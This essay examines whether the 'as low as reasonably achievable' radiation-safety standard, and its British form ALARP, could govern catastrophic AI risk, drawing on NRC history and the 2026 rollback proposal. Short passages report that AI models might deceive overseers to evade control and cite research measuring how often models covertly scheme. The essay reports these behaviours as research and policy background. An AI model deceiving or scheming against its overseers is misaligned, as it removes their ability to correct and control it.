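# Whether an "as low as reasonably achievable" standard would suit catastrophic AI risk

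## What ALARA asks, and the AI risk it might be applied to

"As low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA, is a principle of radiation protection. A nuclear plant, hospital or laboratory that follows it keeps radiation exposure below the legal maximum and continues to reduce it for as long as the effort is reasonable given the cost. A similar duty for AI companies would require them to reduce the chance that an advanced AI system causes or enables a catastrophe as far as they reasonably could, even after meeting every fixed requirement. Few authors have proposed ALARA for AI by name, so we have to infer much of the answer to whether it would suit AI from about fifty years of experience with radiation.

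### The limit and the duty below it

A dose limit is a fixed maximum for radiation exposure that applies regardless of the cost of staying under it. American regulators measure dose in rem or millirem (thousandths of a rem). Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, gives the US limits as 100 millirem a year for a member of the public, on top of background radiation, and 5,000 for a worker. By comparison, a flight across the United States delivers about 3.5 millirem, and the average American receives about 620 a year from all sources, natural and artificial.

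ALARA applies in addition to the dose limits. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian uses of radioactive material, and under the legal wording on its *ALARA* page, licensees must make "every reasonable effort" to keep exposures "as far below the dose limits as practical". They may take into account the state of technology, the cost of an improvement against its benefit to health and safety, and wider social considerations. They may also consider the public interest in having nuclear energy, so the value of the dangerous activity itself counts in deciding what is reasonable. A similar duty for AI would presumably take the benefits of AI into account too.

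The usual reason for reducing doses below a limit that already protects people is the linear no-threshold model (LNT), which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose and that no dose is free of risk. In a July 2026 proposal to drop ALARA and keep the dose limits, the NRC contrasts two kinds of injury. Some tissue damage appears only above a certain dose, which scientists can find by observation, so regulators can prevent the damage by setting a limit below that dose. Radiation-induced cancer is a matter of chance, and under the linear model a smaller dose makes it less likely but does not rule it out.

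The model multiplies the dose by a constant to get the extra risk. By the NRC's calculation, which Pappas reports, 100 millirem every year would raise a person's lifetime chance of dying of cancer from 20 percent to 20.35 percent. The model then gives an increase of 0.175 percentage points for 50 millirem a year and 0.035 for 10. Somebody at 99 millirem is hardly safer than somebody at 101, so the legal limit of 100 marks no natural boundary. In a large enough population, every further cut should prevent a few cancers, so stopping at the limit, or at any other dose above zero, seems arbitrary. Operators must therefore rely entirely on the word "reasonably" to decide when they have done enough.

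The linear model is a working assumption. When the NRC built its current rules on it in 1991, the commission conceded that nobody had firmly established whether very low doses cause cancer. Joslin, Rowell and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t scrap ALARA—modernize it*, argue that ALARA can work without the linear model, because a licensee needs some estimate of how risk varies with dose, but not necessarily a straight line. They are right about the procedure, though if doses below some threshold were harmless, reducing them further would bring no benefit and the duty would rarely require it. ALARA therefore depends on extra precaution still adding some safety. This condition is much weaker than linearity, and it is the one to look for in AI.

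### A choice of shields, and the British version

Suppose ten workers each receive 1 rem a year, a fifth of the legal limit, while servicing a pump. Their combined dose is 10 person-rem, where one person-rem is one rem received by one person. Movable lead sheets would cost $10,000 a year and halve the dose. A concrete wall would cost $50,000 a year and cut the dose by 90%. The regulator values each person-rem avoided at $5,000.

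| Option | Yearly cost | Dose avoided | Value of the dose avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sheets | $10,000 | 5 person-rem | $25,000 |
| Concrete wall | $50,000 | 9 person-rem | $45,000 |

If only a dose limit applied, the plant would be allowed to do nothing. Under ALARA, it should put up the lead sheets, which are worth more than they cost, and it has a good argument for not building the wall. Joslin and colleagues therefore call ALARA an optimization principle, rather than a requirement to minimize dose at any price. The words "as low as" still matter in their account. If one device cuts a dose by 1 millirem and another by 2, and both are worth their cost, the plant should choose the second.

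Britain has a similar but broader and stricter standard, "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which applies to every kind of workplace or public risk, while ALARA applies only to radiation. ALARP also requires employers to take a precaution unless they can show that its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit, whereas ALARA lets licensees weigh costs against benefits with no stated preference for either.

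The test goes back to a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, in which the court weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the duty, gives two extreme cases in *ALARP "at a glance"*. Spending £1 million to spare five staff bruised knees is plainly disproportionate, while spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is plainly proportionate.

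Most choices are less clear-cut than the examples of the knees and the explosion, and the concrete wall is one of them. Choosing the wall over lead sheets costs an extra $40,000 and adds safety worth $20,000. A British employer could not refuse the wall merely because the extra cost is twice the benefit, but would have to show that the cost is grossly disproportionate. HSE gives no formula for gross disproportion, though it says that the larger the initial risk, the greater the disproportion it may expect an employer to bear. Applied to a risk as large as an AI catastrophe, this principle would require safety measures even when they cost far more than the benefit they bring.

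### Catastrophic AI risk

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that an AI system causes or enables mass death, comparable destruction or an irreversible loss of human control. Definitions differ widely in how much harm they require. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or serious disruption of the social and political order. California's frontier AI law requires only that a developer's model would materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, according to the text in ETO AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025). A duty that used the Californian definition would cover events hundreds of times smaller, which are more likely to leave a record that a regulator can learn from.

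There is more agreement on how a catastrophe might come about. A person could use a model to help make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, or to carry out a cyberattack on systems many people depend on. Or the developer could lose control of the model. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists all of these among the dangers the law is meant to prevent, including attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human intervention. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* summarizes an international assessment that also covers slower harms, such as damage to the labor market. A duty aimed at catastrophe would leave those harms to other rules.

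Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, were early to describe these dangers as a problem for regulators. They warned that dangerous abilities can appear in a new model unexpectedly and go undetected, and that a future model might evade control by deceiving the people in charge of it. They judged that the models then on the market did not yet seem to have abilities that dangerous. Developers have since become less sure. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* records that in 2025 several companies released models with heightened safeguards because, after testing, they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help a novice develop a biological weapon.

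The duty would fall on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. In late 2026 the leaders are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese companies are some months behind and produce the best models that anyone can download and run. The term here excludes businesses that only build products on someone else's model, and Buhl and colleagues exclude them too.

### Three kinds of rule

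A regulator can reduce a risk by setting a fixed limit, imposing a duty to keep reducing the risk, or doing both. Arguments about ALARA often go wrong because one side means the duty alone and the other means the duty combined with a limit.

If a worker receives 4,900 millirem in a year and the limit is 5,000, an employer subject only to that limit has complied. If the employer must also keep doses as low as reasonably achievable, it has broken the law if a cheap shield would have halved the dose. Without the limit, that duty would not cap the risk that remains after all reasonable measures are taken. The worker could receive 8,000 millirem and the employer would still comply if every available shield cost more than it was worth.

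American radiation protection has long combined dose limits with ALARA. ABC News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (2026) describes the two as working together, with the limits capping exposure and ALARA reducing it further. For AI, someone would first have to set a limit. Buhl and colleagues offer an illustrative one, which treats a risk as unacceptable if the yearly probability of an event that kills 1,000 or more people reaches one in ten million. Determining whether a given model meets such a limit is harder than writing one, because catastrophic AI risk differs in kind from radiation risk.

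### Routine exposure and rare catastrophe

ALARA governs small, measurable exposures that many people receive routinely. An AI catastrophe would be a rare event of unknown probability, and none has happened.

The harm from low radiation doses can't be measured either. About a fifth of Americans die of solid cancers anyway, and the NRC likens the few extra deaths that very low doses might cause to a signal lost in noise. But regulators can measure the dose, and they estimate the harm by extrapolating from people such as the atomic bomb survivors, who received far larger doses and whose cancers researchers could count. Nobody has a unit for measuring exposure to AI catastrophe, and there are no past AI catastrophes to extrapolate from.

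Rarity also makes it hard to learn from experience. Suppose a million people each run an extra one-in-a-million risk of death every year. On average one of them dies each year, and over time investigators could in principle notice. Now suppose there is instead a one-in-a-million chance each year of a single event that kills all of them. The average toll is still one death a year, but in almost every year nobody dies. Ten years without the event would be very likely at those odds, and still about 99 percent likely if the true chance were one in a thousand, so a developer could underestimate the risk by a factor of a thousand and probably still go a decade without an accident.

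A weak rule may also be harder to correct in AI than in nuclear power. A regulator who requires too little of nuclear plants can tighten the rule later, though the delay will cause some cancers. If a weak AI rule led to an irreversible loss of control, there might be nobody able to tighten it.

A rare, catastrophic reactor accident is a closer match for the AI case than a maintenance worker's yearly dose, but ALARA is not the main tool for preventing such accidents. Joslin and colleagues observe that engineers have well-developed methods for estimating the probability of reactor accidents but have made little use of them in ALARA decisions. ALARP is the better precedent here, since HSE applies it to explosions as well as minor injuries. We can still learn from the American record how companies and inspectors behave under a duty to do whatever is reasonable, but much less about how well such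 a duty prevents disasters.

Without a measurable dose, developers would also have to show compliance differently. A nuclear plant can produce dose records and invoices for shielding, but an AI developer would have to argue that it complies, probably in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. As Buhl and colleagues describe the method, the developer states what it must show, gives the arguments and evidence, and specifies the conditions under which they hold, and the reader assumes the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them. A developer might argue, for example, that its model could not give serious help to someone who wanted to build a weapon because it fails every test of the skills needed. The rule, rather than the safety case, has to define "safe enough",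 whether through a limit, a duty to keep reducing risk, or both.

If governments imposed the duty, a hopeful prediction is that AI developers would reduce risk proportionately, spending most on the precautions that lower it most and stopping when more money added little safety. A gloomier prediction is that the duty would entrench established firms. They could afford the staff and paperwork, their existing habits would become the standard of what is reasonable, and newcomers would stay out. The duty might also produce safety theater, meaning activity that shows compliance or concern without reducing the risk. Developers would then write longer safety cases about models that were no less dangerous than before. Entrenchment and theater could easily occur together, since a large firm can pay for a show of safety that a small one cannot.

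## How regulators interpreted "reasonably"

How much a duty to act reasonably demands depends on who decides what is reasonable. American regulators published a dollar value for avoiding radiation dose but let each plant choose how much to spend, and plants generally spent far more than that. British regulators explicitly favored safety and gave a rough scale for how strongly to favor it, and they too now face complaints that operators spend too much on tiny risks. In the United States, separate rules covered reactor accidents, the part of nuclear safety most like an AI catastrophe.

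### From "practicable" to "reasonably achievable"

Loewen (2011), in *Is ALARA reform needed?*, traces the idea to the Manhattan Project, where the health physicist Robert Stone used phrases such as "as low an exposure as possible". Loewen, a critic of ALARA and the incoming president of the American Nuclear Society, was giving personal views in this speech. In Loewen's account, the main change of outlook came in 1954, when the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements stopped calling the maximum dose a "tolerance dose", which people can take without harm, and began calling it a "permissible dose", which may do some harm that the authorities have decided to allow. The council believed that even the smallest dose could cause genetic mutations. That possible harm is a reason to keep doses well below the limit.

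In 1959 the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body that advises regulators worldwide, recommended keeping radiation doses "as low as practicable". The US Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, proposed similar wording for its regulations in 1970. Accounts differ on when "reasonably achievable" replaced "practicable". Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) dates the introduction of ALARA to 1971, while Loewen dates the new wording in the federal code to 1977. The NRC describes the change as a move from cutting doses wherever possible to making reasonable efforts to cut them.

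The American duty was fairly soft at first. Under the text Loewen quotes, licensees "should" make every reasonable effort. The NRC made the duty binding in 1991, when it rewrote its radiation standards, 10 CFR Part 20. From then on, licensees had to use procedures and engineering controls, so far as practical, to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable. An inspector could fault a plant for omitting a precaution that no regulation mentioned.

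The 1991 revision also left a fairly high limit for workers. The NRC set it at 5 rem a year so that a worker's risk of dying from radiation-induced cancer would roughly equal the risk of death in industries without radiation. By then the ICRP recommended an average of 2 rem a year over five years, but the NRC declined to adopt that limit. One reason, according to McDermott (2026) in *Nuclear regulators want to eliminate a foundational safety principal*, was that workers already received less than the ICRP's figure and changing regulations is costly. But workers received so little largely because of ALARA, and the NRC itself attributes their low doses to programs generally founded on it. The 5 rem limit looked acceptable partly because the ALARA duty kept doses down as a stricter limit would have. A regulator who drops the duty but keeps the limit loses that reason for accepting it.

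Once the duty was binding, courts had to decide whether an injured worker could sue over it. Two federal courts gave opposite answers in 1995, as the lawyers David Wiedis and Donald Jose recounted in a 1996 article reproduced with Loewen's speech. In San Diego, an electrician with leukemia sued over work at the San Onofre nuclear plant. His monitors had recorded only 31 millirem, far below the limit, but he argued that they had missed specks of reactor fuel he had inhaled or swallowed. The judge let the jury decide whether the plant had kept exposures as low as reasonably achievable, and allowed it to find the plant liable even if every dose was within the legal limit. The jury sided with the defendants.

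The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that heard the litigation over the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, held that only the dose limits defined a plant's duty to the people suing it. The judges thought that a standard as vague as ALARA "would give no real guidance to operators" and would let juries set safety levels plant by plant. Wiedis and Jose agreed, calling ALARA a "professional philosophy of excellence" not designed for lawsuits. Legislators who copied the wording into an AI law would need to decide in advance whether it also defined a developer's duty in lawsuits, because juries may disagree about what it requires even if technical inspectors can apply it with some consistency.

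### A price for each person-rem

The NRC first set a dollar value for judging what was reasonable in 1975, in Appendix I to 10 CFR Part 50, which governs the radioactive material that reactors release in normal operation. Appendix I set design objectives for the dose to the most exposed neighbor, such as 3 millirem a year to the whole body from liquid releases. It also required reactor designers to add cleanup equipment, starting with the most cost-effective, as long as each item reduced the dose to the population within 50 miles enough to justify its cost. The NRC valued each person-rem avoided at $1,000.

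The agency called this figure "an interim measure", but Loewen could still quote it as current law 36 years later. Appendix I at least let operators know when they could stop reducing releases, though there was no equivalent for workers' doses. A trial judge in the Three Mile Island litigation noted that keeping releases within Appendix I levels counted as conclusive proof of compliance with ALARA.

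For its own decisions about new regulations, the NRC later derived a price from two numbers:

price per person-rem = value of a statistical life × expected deaths per person-rem

The value of a statistical life is the amount people will pay to remove small risks that add up to one expected death. If 100,000 people would each pay $90 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, the value is $9 million.

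In 1995 the NRC multiplied $3 million, its value for a life, by 7.3 deaths per 10,000 person-rem and rounded the result from $2,190 to $2,000 per person-rem. This price covered only harm to health, whereas the NRC's earlier figure of $1,000 had covered all consequences outside the plant, including property damage. The current figure appears in a revision of the same document, NUREG-1530. A 2022 Federal Register notice gives the inputs as $9 million per life and 5.8 cancer deaths per 10,000 person-rem, which make $5,220, or $5,200 after rounding, in 2014 dollars. The risk coefficient had fallen by about a fifth since 1995, but the price rose because the value of a life had tripled.

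Suppose a plant is about to overhaul some valves and could put up a shield for $80,000. The shield would spare the maintenance crew 9 person-rem, but the workers who install it would receive 1 person-rem, so it would reduce the total dose by 8 person-rem. Every worker would stay below the legal limit with or without the shield.

| Price per person-rem | Value of 8 person-rem avoided | Is the $80,000 shield worth its cost? |
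|---|---|---|
| $1,000 (1975) | $8,000 | No |
| $2,000 (1995) | $16,000 | No |
| $5,200 (2022) | $41,600 | No |
| $20,000 (a hypothetical plant's own figure) | $160,000 | Yes |

The shield breaks even at $10,000 per person-rem. The official prices are all lower, so under any of them the plant can leave the shield out and still claim to have done what is reasonable. The last row matters because NUREG-1530 did not require plants to stop at the official price, and many used higher figures of their own.

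### How plants lost sight of the stopping point

In 2015 three petitioners asked the NRC to abandon the linear model, raise the worker limit to 10 rem and remove ALARA, arguing in part that low doses of radiation are good for people. Supporters added that ALARA had imposed excessive costs and held back innovation. The NRC refused in August 2021. It explained that compliance depends on whether a licensee has taken reasonable measures to track exposures and, if necessary, reduce them, not on whether it has reached the lowest possible dose or used every available method.

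In its 2026 proposal, the NRC stands by this description of the law but concedes that practice has departed from it. Licensees could not tell when they had reduced doses enough, and judgments about what was reasonable were too subjective, which left room for selective or inconsistent enforcement. Plants differ widely in how much they will spend to avoid a person-rem, and their figures generally "significantly exceed" the official figure. Over time, the agency says, the reasonableness test became an expectation that a plant would use any available means of reducing dose, however small the benefit.

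The NRC blames the linear model together with the threat of enforcement. Under the linear model, there is always some risk left to reduce. Overspending on shielding breaks no rule, but an operator who underspends may have to defend the decision to an inspector. The cautious choice is therefore to buy the shielding, and once most plants have it, a plant without it looks careless.

Plants' use of another rule fits this explanation. Since 1991 the NRC has let licensees plan "special exposures", in which a worker may exceed the annual limit in exceptional circumstances. No licensee has ever reported one. The NRC attributes this to the paperwork and to the procedure's reputation as a last resort, which probably explains most of it. Even so, plants have brought in extra workers or shielding, at a cost the agency considers out of proportion to the risk, rather than use a permission they already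 had.

The NRC wrote its account in response to a presidential order that had already condemned ALARA, which might be a reason to discount the account, but the complaint is much older than the order. Loewen quotes two health physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, J.A. Auxier and H.W. Dickson, who warned in 1981 against using ALARA as "a ratchet regulation". Some supporters of the principle make the same complaint. Joslin and colleagues, who want to keep ALARA, accept that the balancing in "reasonably achievable" has weakened. Amir Bahadori, a health physicist at Kansas State University who approves of ALARA at its core, told Nuclear News that people have "consistently misinterpreted" it.

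It is fairly clear that the duty became heavier over time, but how much heavier is less certain, and the NRC expects its entire package of changes to save the industry only about $9.5 million a year. The duty became heavier without anyone amending it, which should worry anyone drafting an AI law. Once a legislature has put the word "reasonable" in a law, inspectors, company lawyers and cautious managers will decide what it means.

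### Gross disproportion in Britain

The British test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1949. The side of an underground roadway had collapsed and killed a miner named Edwards, and his widow sued the National Coal Board, which ran the nationalized mines. The law required secure roadways but excused an owner who could show that providing them was not reasonably practicable. The board argued that it could not afford to shore up every roadway. The court rejected this defense because the board had not weighed the danger in this roadway against the cost of supporting it. Lord Justice Asquith said that an owner escapes liability only by showing that the risk was insignificant compared with the sacrifice needed to avert it.

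This put the burden of proof on the employer, and Parliament kept it there in the 1974 Health and Safety at Work Act. The European Commission later argued that the words "reasonably practicable" made British employers' duty too weak, but the European Court of Justice dismissed its case in 2007.

Inspectors often start by asking whether an employer has followed recognized good practice. For larger decisions, HSE sorts risks into three bands, which it developed for nuclear power in *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* (1988) and extended to other industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001).

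| Band | Yearly chance of death for one person | What the employer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public | Reduce the risk or stop, whatever the benefits, except in extraordinary circumstances |
| Tolerable | Between the upper and lower boundaries | Reduce the risk until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate |
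| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Keep up existing controls |

The legal duty still applies in the lowest band, but regulators would not usually press for further risk reduction there. The bands therefore combine an upper limit, a duty to reduce risk below it, and a rough lower boundary for regulators' attention. American ALARA had a limit and a duty for workers' doses, but no lower boundary.

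HSE has suggested multipliers, known as disproportion factors, for judging gross disproportion. At the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor in the 1980s, it proposed that costs might have to reach up to three times the benefits before an employer could refuse a measure that protects workers. For the public, it suggested a factor of about 2 where the risk was low and 10 where it was high.

The $80,000 shield had a benefit worth $41,600 at the current American price, so its cost was 1.9 times its benefit. With a disproportion factor of 3, a British plant that used the same price would have to spend up to $124,800 and would install the shield. If the workers' risk were low enough to justify a factor of only 1.5, the limit would be $62,400 and the plant could leave the shield out. The decision therefore depends on the choice of factor, which is a judgment about how much to favor safety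 that no measurement can settle.

HSE also treats accidents that kill many people at once separately. Under its 2001 document, an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its chance is higher than one in 5,000 a year. Britain's nuclear inspectors use much stricter targets for accidents at a nuclear site that would eventually kill 100 or more people. The chance should be no higher than one in 100,000 a year, and ideally below one in 10 million. Between these figures, the operator has to keep reducing the risk for as long as doing so is reasonably practicable. This is probably the nearest existing precedent for applying a reasonableness duty to catastrophe.

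In 2025 the British government's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, led by the economist John Fingleton, concluded that regulators and industry were applying ALARP disproportionately, putting effort and money into further reducing risks that were already very low. It blamed a risk-averse culture and wanted the system to give more weight to proportionality. Britain already had written bands, a lower boundary and suggested multipliers, so the vagueness of the American wording can't fully explain what happened in the United States. Operators in both countries face consequences for doing too little and seldom get credit for stopping at the right point.

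### Different rules for reactor accidents

To control the chance of a meltdown, American regulators have relied less on ALARA than on three other tools, which treat cost very differently.

The first is a floor set by the Atomic Energy Act, which requires "adequate protection" of public health and safety. A federal appeals court ruled in 1987 that the NRC may not consider cost when it decides what is adequate. If a plant falls below this level, its owner has to fix it or shut it down, even if the repair costs more than the plant is worth. The standard's weakness is that it has no numerical definition. The NRC generally presumes that a plant provides adequate protection if it complies with the agency's regulations.

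In 1986 the NRC added safety goals, which state how much risk from reactors the public should have to accept. For an average person living near a plant, the chance of being killed promptly by a reactor accident should not exceed a thousandth of the chance of dying in all other accidents. That limit is about 5 in 10 million a year. Likewise, the risk of fatal cancer from reactor operation should not exceed a thousandth of the risk from all other causes. The NRC uses the goals to judge whether its regulations as a whole are strict enough, and a plant that misses one isn't breaking the law.

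The third tool is the backfit rule, which restricts the NRC's power to demand changes at plants it has already licensed. Unless a change is needed for adequate protection or to bring a plant into compliance, the agency must show that the change would substantially increase safety and that the increase justifies the cost. British law instead puts the burden on the operator, who has to make an improvement unless they can show that it costs far too much.

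For a rare accident, the result of this cost test depends heavily on an estimated probability. Suppose a $20 million modification would prevent an accident that has a one-in-100,000 chance of happening each year and would expose the population to 5 million person-rem. Over 30 years, the modification would avoid an expected 1,500 person-rem, worth $7.8 million at $5,200 per person-rem. Leaving aside property damage, the NRC could not justify it. If the true probability is one in 10,000, the benefit is $78 million and the NRC could easily justify the modification.

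After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the NRC's staff proposed requiring filters on the vents of American reactors with containment designs like Fukushima's, so that operators could relieve pressure in a meltdown while releasing less radioactive material. The staff conceded that, because a meltdown was so unlikely, the benefits they could quantify did not cover the cost, but they argued for the filters on other grounds, such as uncertainty about how accidents unfold. The commissioners never required them. They may have been right, but the episode shows that regulators can decide not to require a precaution because they estimate a low probability of disaster, even when such a disaster has just happened elsewhere.

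The complaints about chasing single millirems concern routine exposure, which is a different problem from preventing a meltdown. Proposals to apply ALARA to catastrophic AI risk would use it where American nuclear regulators instead used a minimum safety standard set without regard to cost, a set of numerical goals and a cost test. Britain did extend its reasonableness duty to major accidents, but it also set numerical targets and deliberately weighted the duty in favor of safety.

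### The American retreat

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which aims to quadruple American nuclear capacity to 400 gigawatts by 2050. It directed the NRC to reconsider both the linear model and ALARA, on the grounds that they "lack sound scientific basis and produce irrational results" (quoted in Zhang 2026, *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*).

The Energy Department, which oversees its own reactors and laboratories, acted first. Joslin and colleagues report that it removed ALARA in January 2026 without adopting a direct replacement, and that it cited "economic and operational burdens" among its reasons. Zhang dates the change to 2025 and adds that the department held no public rulemaking.

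The NRC published its own proposal in July 2026 and rejected half of the order's premise. The agency keeps the linear model because it found no alternative ready for regulators to use. It also concluded that the science does not support a pass-or-fail system, in which a dose under the limit would need no further attention. A 2020 analysis that the agency cites suggests that a harmless dose, if one exists, is no higher than 1 rem. The worker limit is 5 rem a year, so it marks an accepted level of risk, as it did in 1991.

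The NRC's proposal would remove ALARA from all of its regulations and guidance. The agency decided that clarifying the word "reasonably" would not permanently solve the problem. In *Modern Regulation for a New Nuclear Era*, its chairman, Nieh, objects to "an open-ended expectation that exposure should always be reduced further". In the press release announcing the proposal, the NRC (2026) said that keeping ALARA can add cost and complexity "without a measurable safety benefit". This claim is weaker than it sounds, because nobody could measure a benefit at such low doses even if there were one.

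The NRC proposes replacing ALARA with a graded approach, in which set protective steps apply once an expected dose passes a stated level. It includes two existing requirements, that an employer train a worker at 100 millirem a year and monitor the worker's individual dose at 500. For any further measure, such as a shield, a licensee could compare the cost with $5,200 per person-rem averted and omit the measure if it costs more. Licensees would not need to analyze doses to the public below 25 millirem a year. Many AI companies' safety policies similarly tie extra safeguards to capability thresholds, which are stated abilities that a model may turn out to have.

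The proposal also changes the purpose of reducing doses to the public. The NRC now says that reductions below the limit are meant to provide a margin against accidentally exceeding it, rather than to lower the chance of cancer. Suppose a $100 adjustment would spare 50 neighbors of a plant 20 millirem each. That is 1 person-rem, worth $5,200 by the agency's figures, so ALARA would call for the adjustment, but the proposed guidance would not require anyone to look for it.

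The main dose limits would stay the same, as officials stress, but the exceptions would widen. If a worker had received 2 rem in each of the last four years, using 8 of the 25 rem that the limit allows over five years, an employer could permit up to 10 rem this year. That is twice the annual limit, and it would take less paperwork than a special exposure requires. Licensees' requests for a public limit above 100 millirem would no longer be capped at 500. The standard for radioactive releases would rise from 10 to 25 millirem a year. The NRC estimates that 70 years of exposure at the old level causes about 0.04 fatal cancers per 100 people, compared with about 0.09 at the new level.

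Edwin Lyman, director of nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, told McDermott that ALARA became a political target because people wrongly believe it demands the lowest possible dose at any cost. He said that it allows tradeoffs and that the NRC should improve it. In the group's *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026), he argues that the proposal would expose workers and the public to more radiation "just to save the nuclear industry money". The NRC expects doses to stay far below the limits, partly because work in high-radiation areas is slow and expensive. This is plausible for existing plants, whose equipment and habits are already in place, but less reassuring for new designs, where engineers decide early how much shielding to build in.

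Kathryn Higley, president of the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, likes parts of the proposal but worries about the 5-rem worker limit. Average doses have been far below that limit with ALARA in place, and Higley told McDermott that the United States may need to align with international practice if the principle is dropped. This seems to me the strongest objection, because it doesn't depend on ALARA having worked well. Even if the NRC accepted every complaint about vagueness, it would still owe workers a lower limit to replace the duty it removed.

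Joslin and colleagues would keep ALARA but make its calculations explicit. They would have licensees test each decision against several plausible relationships between dose and cancer, rather than the linear one alone, and allow for the chance that shields and procedures work less well in practice than on paper. Part of their argument is that a structured way of weighing cost against safety would make the NRC's decisions easier to defend in court. The 2024 ADVANCE Act requires the NRC to regulate efficiently while still ensuring adequate protection, and since a Supreme Court decision that year, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of such words.

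Joslin and colleagues are closer to the NRC on the arithmetic than the public argument suggests, since both would let a licensee refuse a measure that costs more than it is worth. But Joslin and colleagues would still make the licensee choose the most protective option that passes this test, while the NRC is mainly concerned with keeping doses under the limit. The new system would still require judgment. Nicole Martinez, a health physicist at Clemson University who supports the move to a graded approach, told Nuclear News that some of the changes may be "just a different type of subjectivity". She would start individual monitoring at 100 millirem rather than 500, but neither number follows from the science.

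The NRC had not issued a final rule by early December 2026. Public comments closed on August 31, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) lists February 17, 2027, as the planned publication date. Until a final rule takes effect, ALARA binds the commercial plants, hospitals and laboratories that the NRC licenses.

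## The case for a reasonableness duty on AI developers

While the NRC is trying to retire ALARA, some safety engineers and lawyers want AI developers to follow a similar standard, usually its stricter British form, ALARP. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, bring ALARP into safety cases for frontier models. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, finds it already implied in European law. Buhl and colleagues defend the kind of regulation ALARP belongs to, in which a regulator sets a safety goal and the developer must show that it has met it, though they don't argue for ALARP by name.

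### Improving below the threshold

A fixed threshold gives a developer no reason to improve once its model has passed. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, reports in a comparison of company policies that xAI's August 2025 framework would keep the company's models below a 50 percent rate of dishonest answers on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. A model that lied 49 percent of the time on the test would pass. If engineers then found a cheap way to bring the rate down to 20 percent, the company could ignore it and still meet the threshold. Under a reasonableness duty, it would have to use the method or show that it cost too much.

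Buhl and colleagues similarly object that detailed safety rules give developers little incentive to invent practices the rules don't mention. A regulator that wanted to set a tougher risk threshold would have to know how far developers could reasonably reduce the risk, and would have to keep revising the threshold as they learned to reduce it further.

A reasonableness duty adjusts to changes in cost and risk without any revision to the law. Suppose a monitoring system costs $60 million a year and reduces risk by an amount worth $10 million. With a disproportion factor of 3, a developer has to spend up to three times the value of the risk reduction, or $30 million, so it could refuse to install this system. If engineers later bring the cost down to $15 million, the developer has to install it. The developer would also have to install it if the cost stayed at $60 million but newer, more dangerous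 models made the monitoring worth $25 million, because the limit would then be $75 million.

AI safety methods improve quickly. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research on deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason through written safety rules before it acts. The method reduced the rate of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend, from over 10 percent to under 1 percent. Under a reasonableness duty, a developer that skipped this method today would need a good explanation, although nobody could have faulted a developer for not using it before it existed.

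*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces this way of regulating to the British nuclear industry, which adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to a 1957 fire at Windscale. The reasoning was that regulators should set goals and leave the means to operators, since detailed rules fall behind in an industry that changes fast. Offshore oil and the railways followed after their own disasters, as did high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. This history is evidence that governments found the approach attractive, which is weaker than evidence that it works. Habli and colleagues favor safety cases, but they concede that industries adopted them because they looked sensible and that there is no conclusive evidence that they are useful.

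### Burden of proof and unknown risks

If the British rule were applied to AI, the burden of proof would fall on developers, who know the most. Buhl and colleagues point out that frontier companies employ much of the relevant expertise and learn about new models first, and that some of what their staff know is hard to pass on even if the law requires them to share it. To mandate a particular filter, a regulator would have to find out how often users get around it, what it costs to run and what alternatives might work. The developer probably has most of this information in its records.

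Only the British version of the duty has this advantage, because in the United States the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has to justify most new demands on existing nuclear plants.

The duty can also work where nobody knows what level of risk is safe. To apply a threshold, someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable and then measure whether a model is below it. Under a reasonableness duty, a developer can often just compare the model with and without a safeguard. Suppose a $1 million security measure would halve the yearly chance of a catastrophe that would do $100 billion in damage. The measure is worth its cost if that chance is above one in 50,000. With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer would have to buy it if the chance were above one in 500,000. A developer that cannot show the chance is lower than that should pay for the measure, even if it doesn't know the true probability.

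This argument is strong for cheap safeguards but weaker for expensive ones. If the measure cost $1 billion, the decision would depend on whether the yearly chance of catastrophe was closer to one in 100 or one in 10,000, and whether the measure really halved it.

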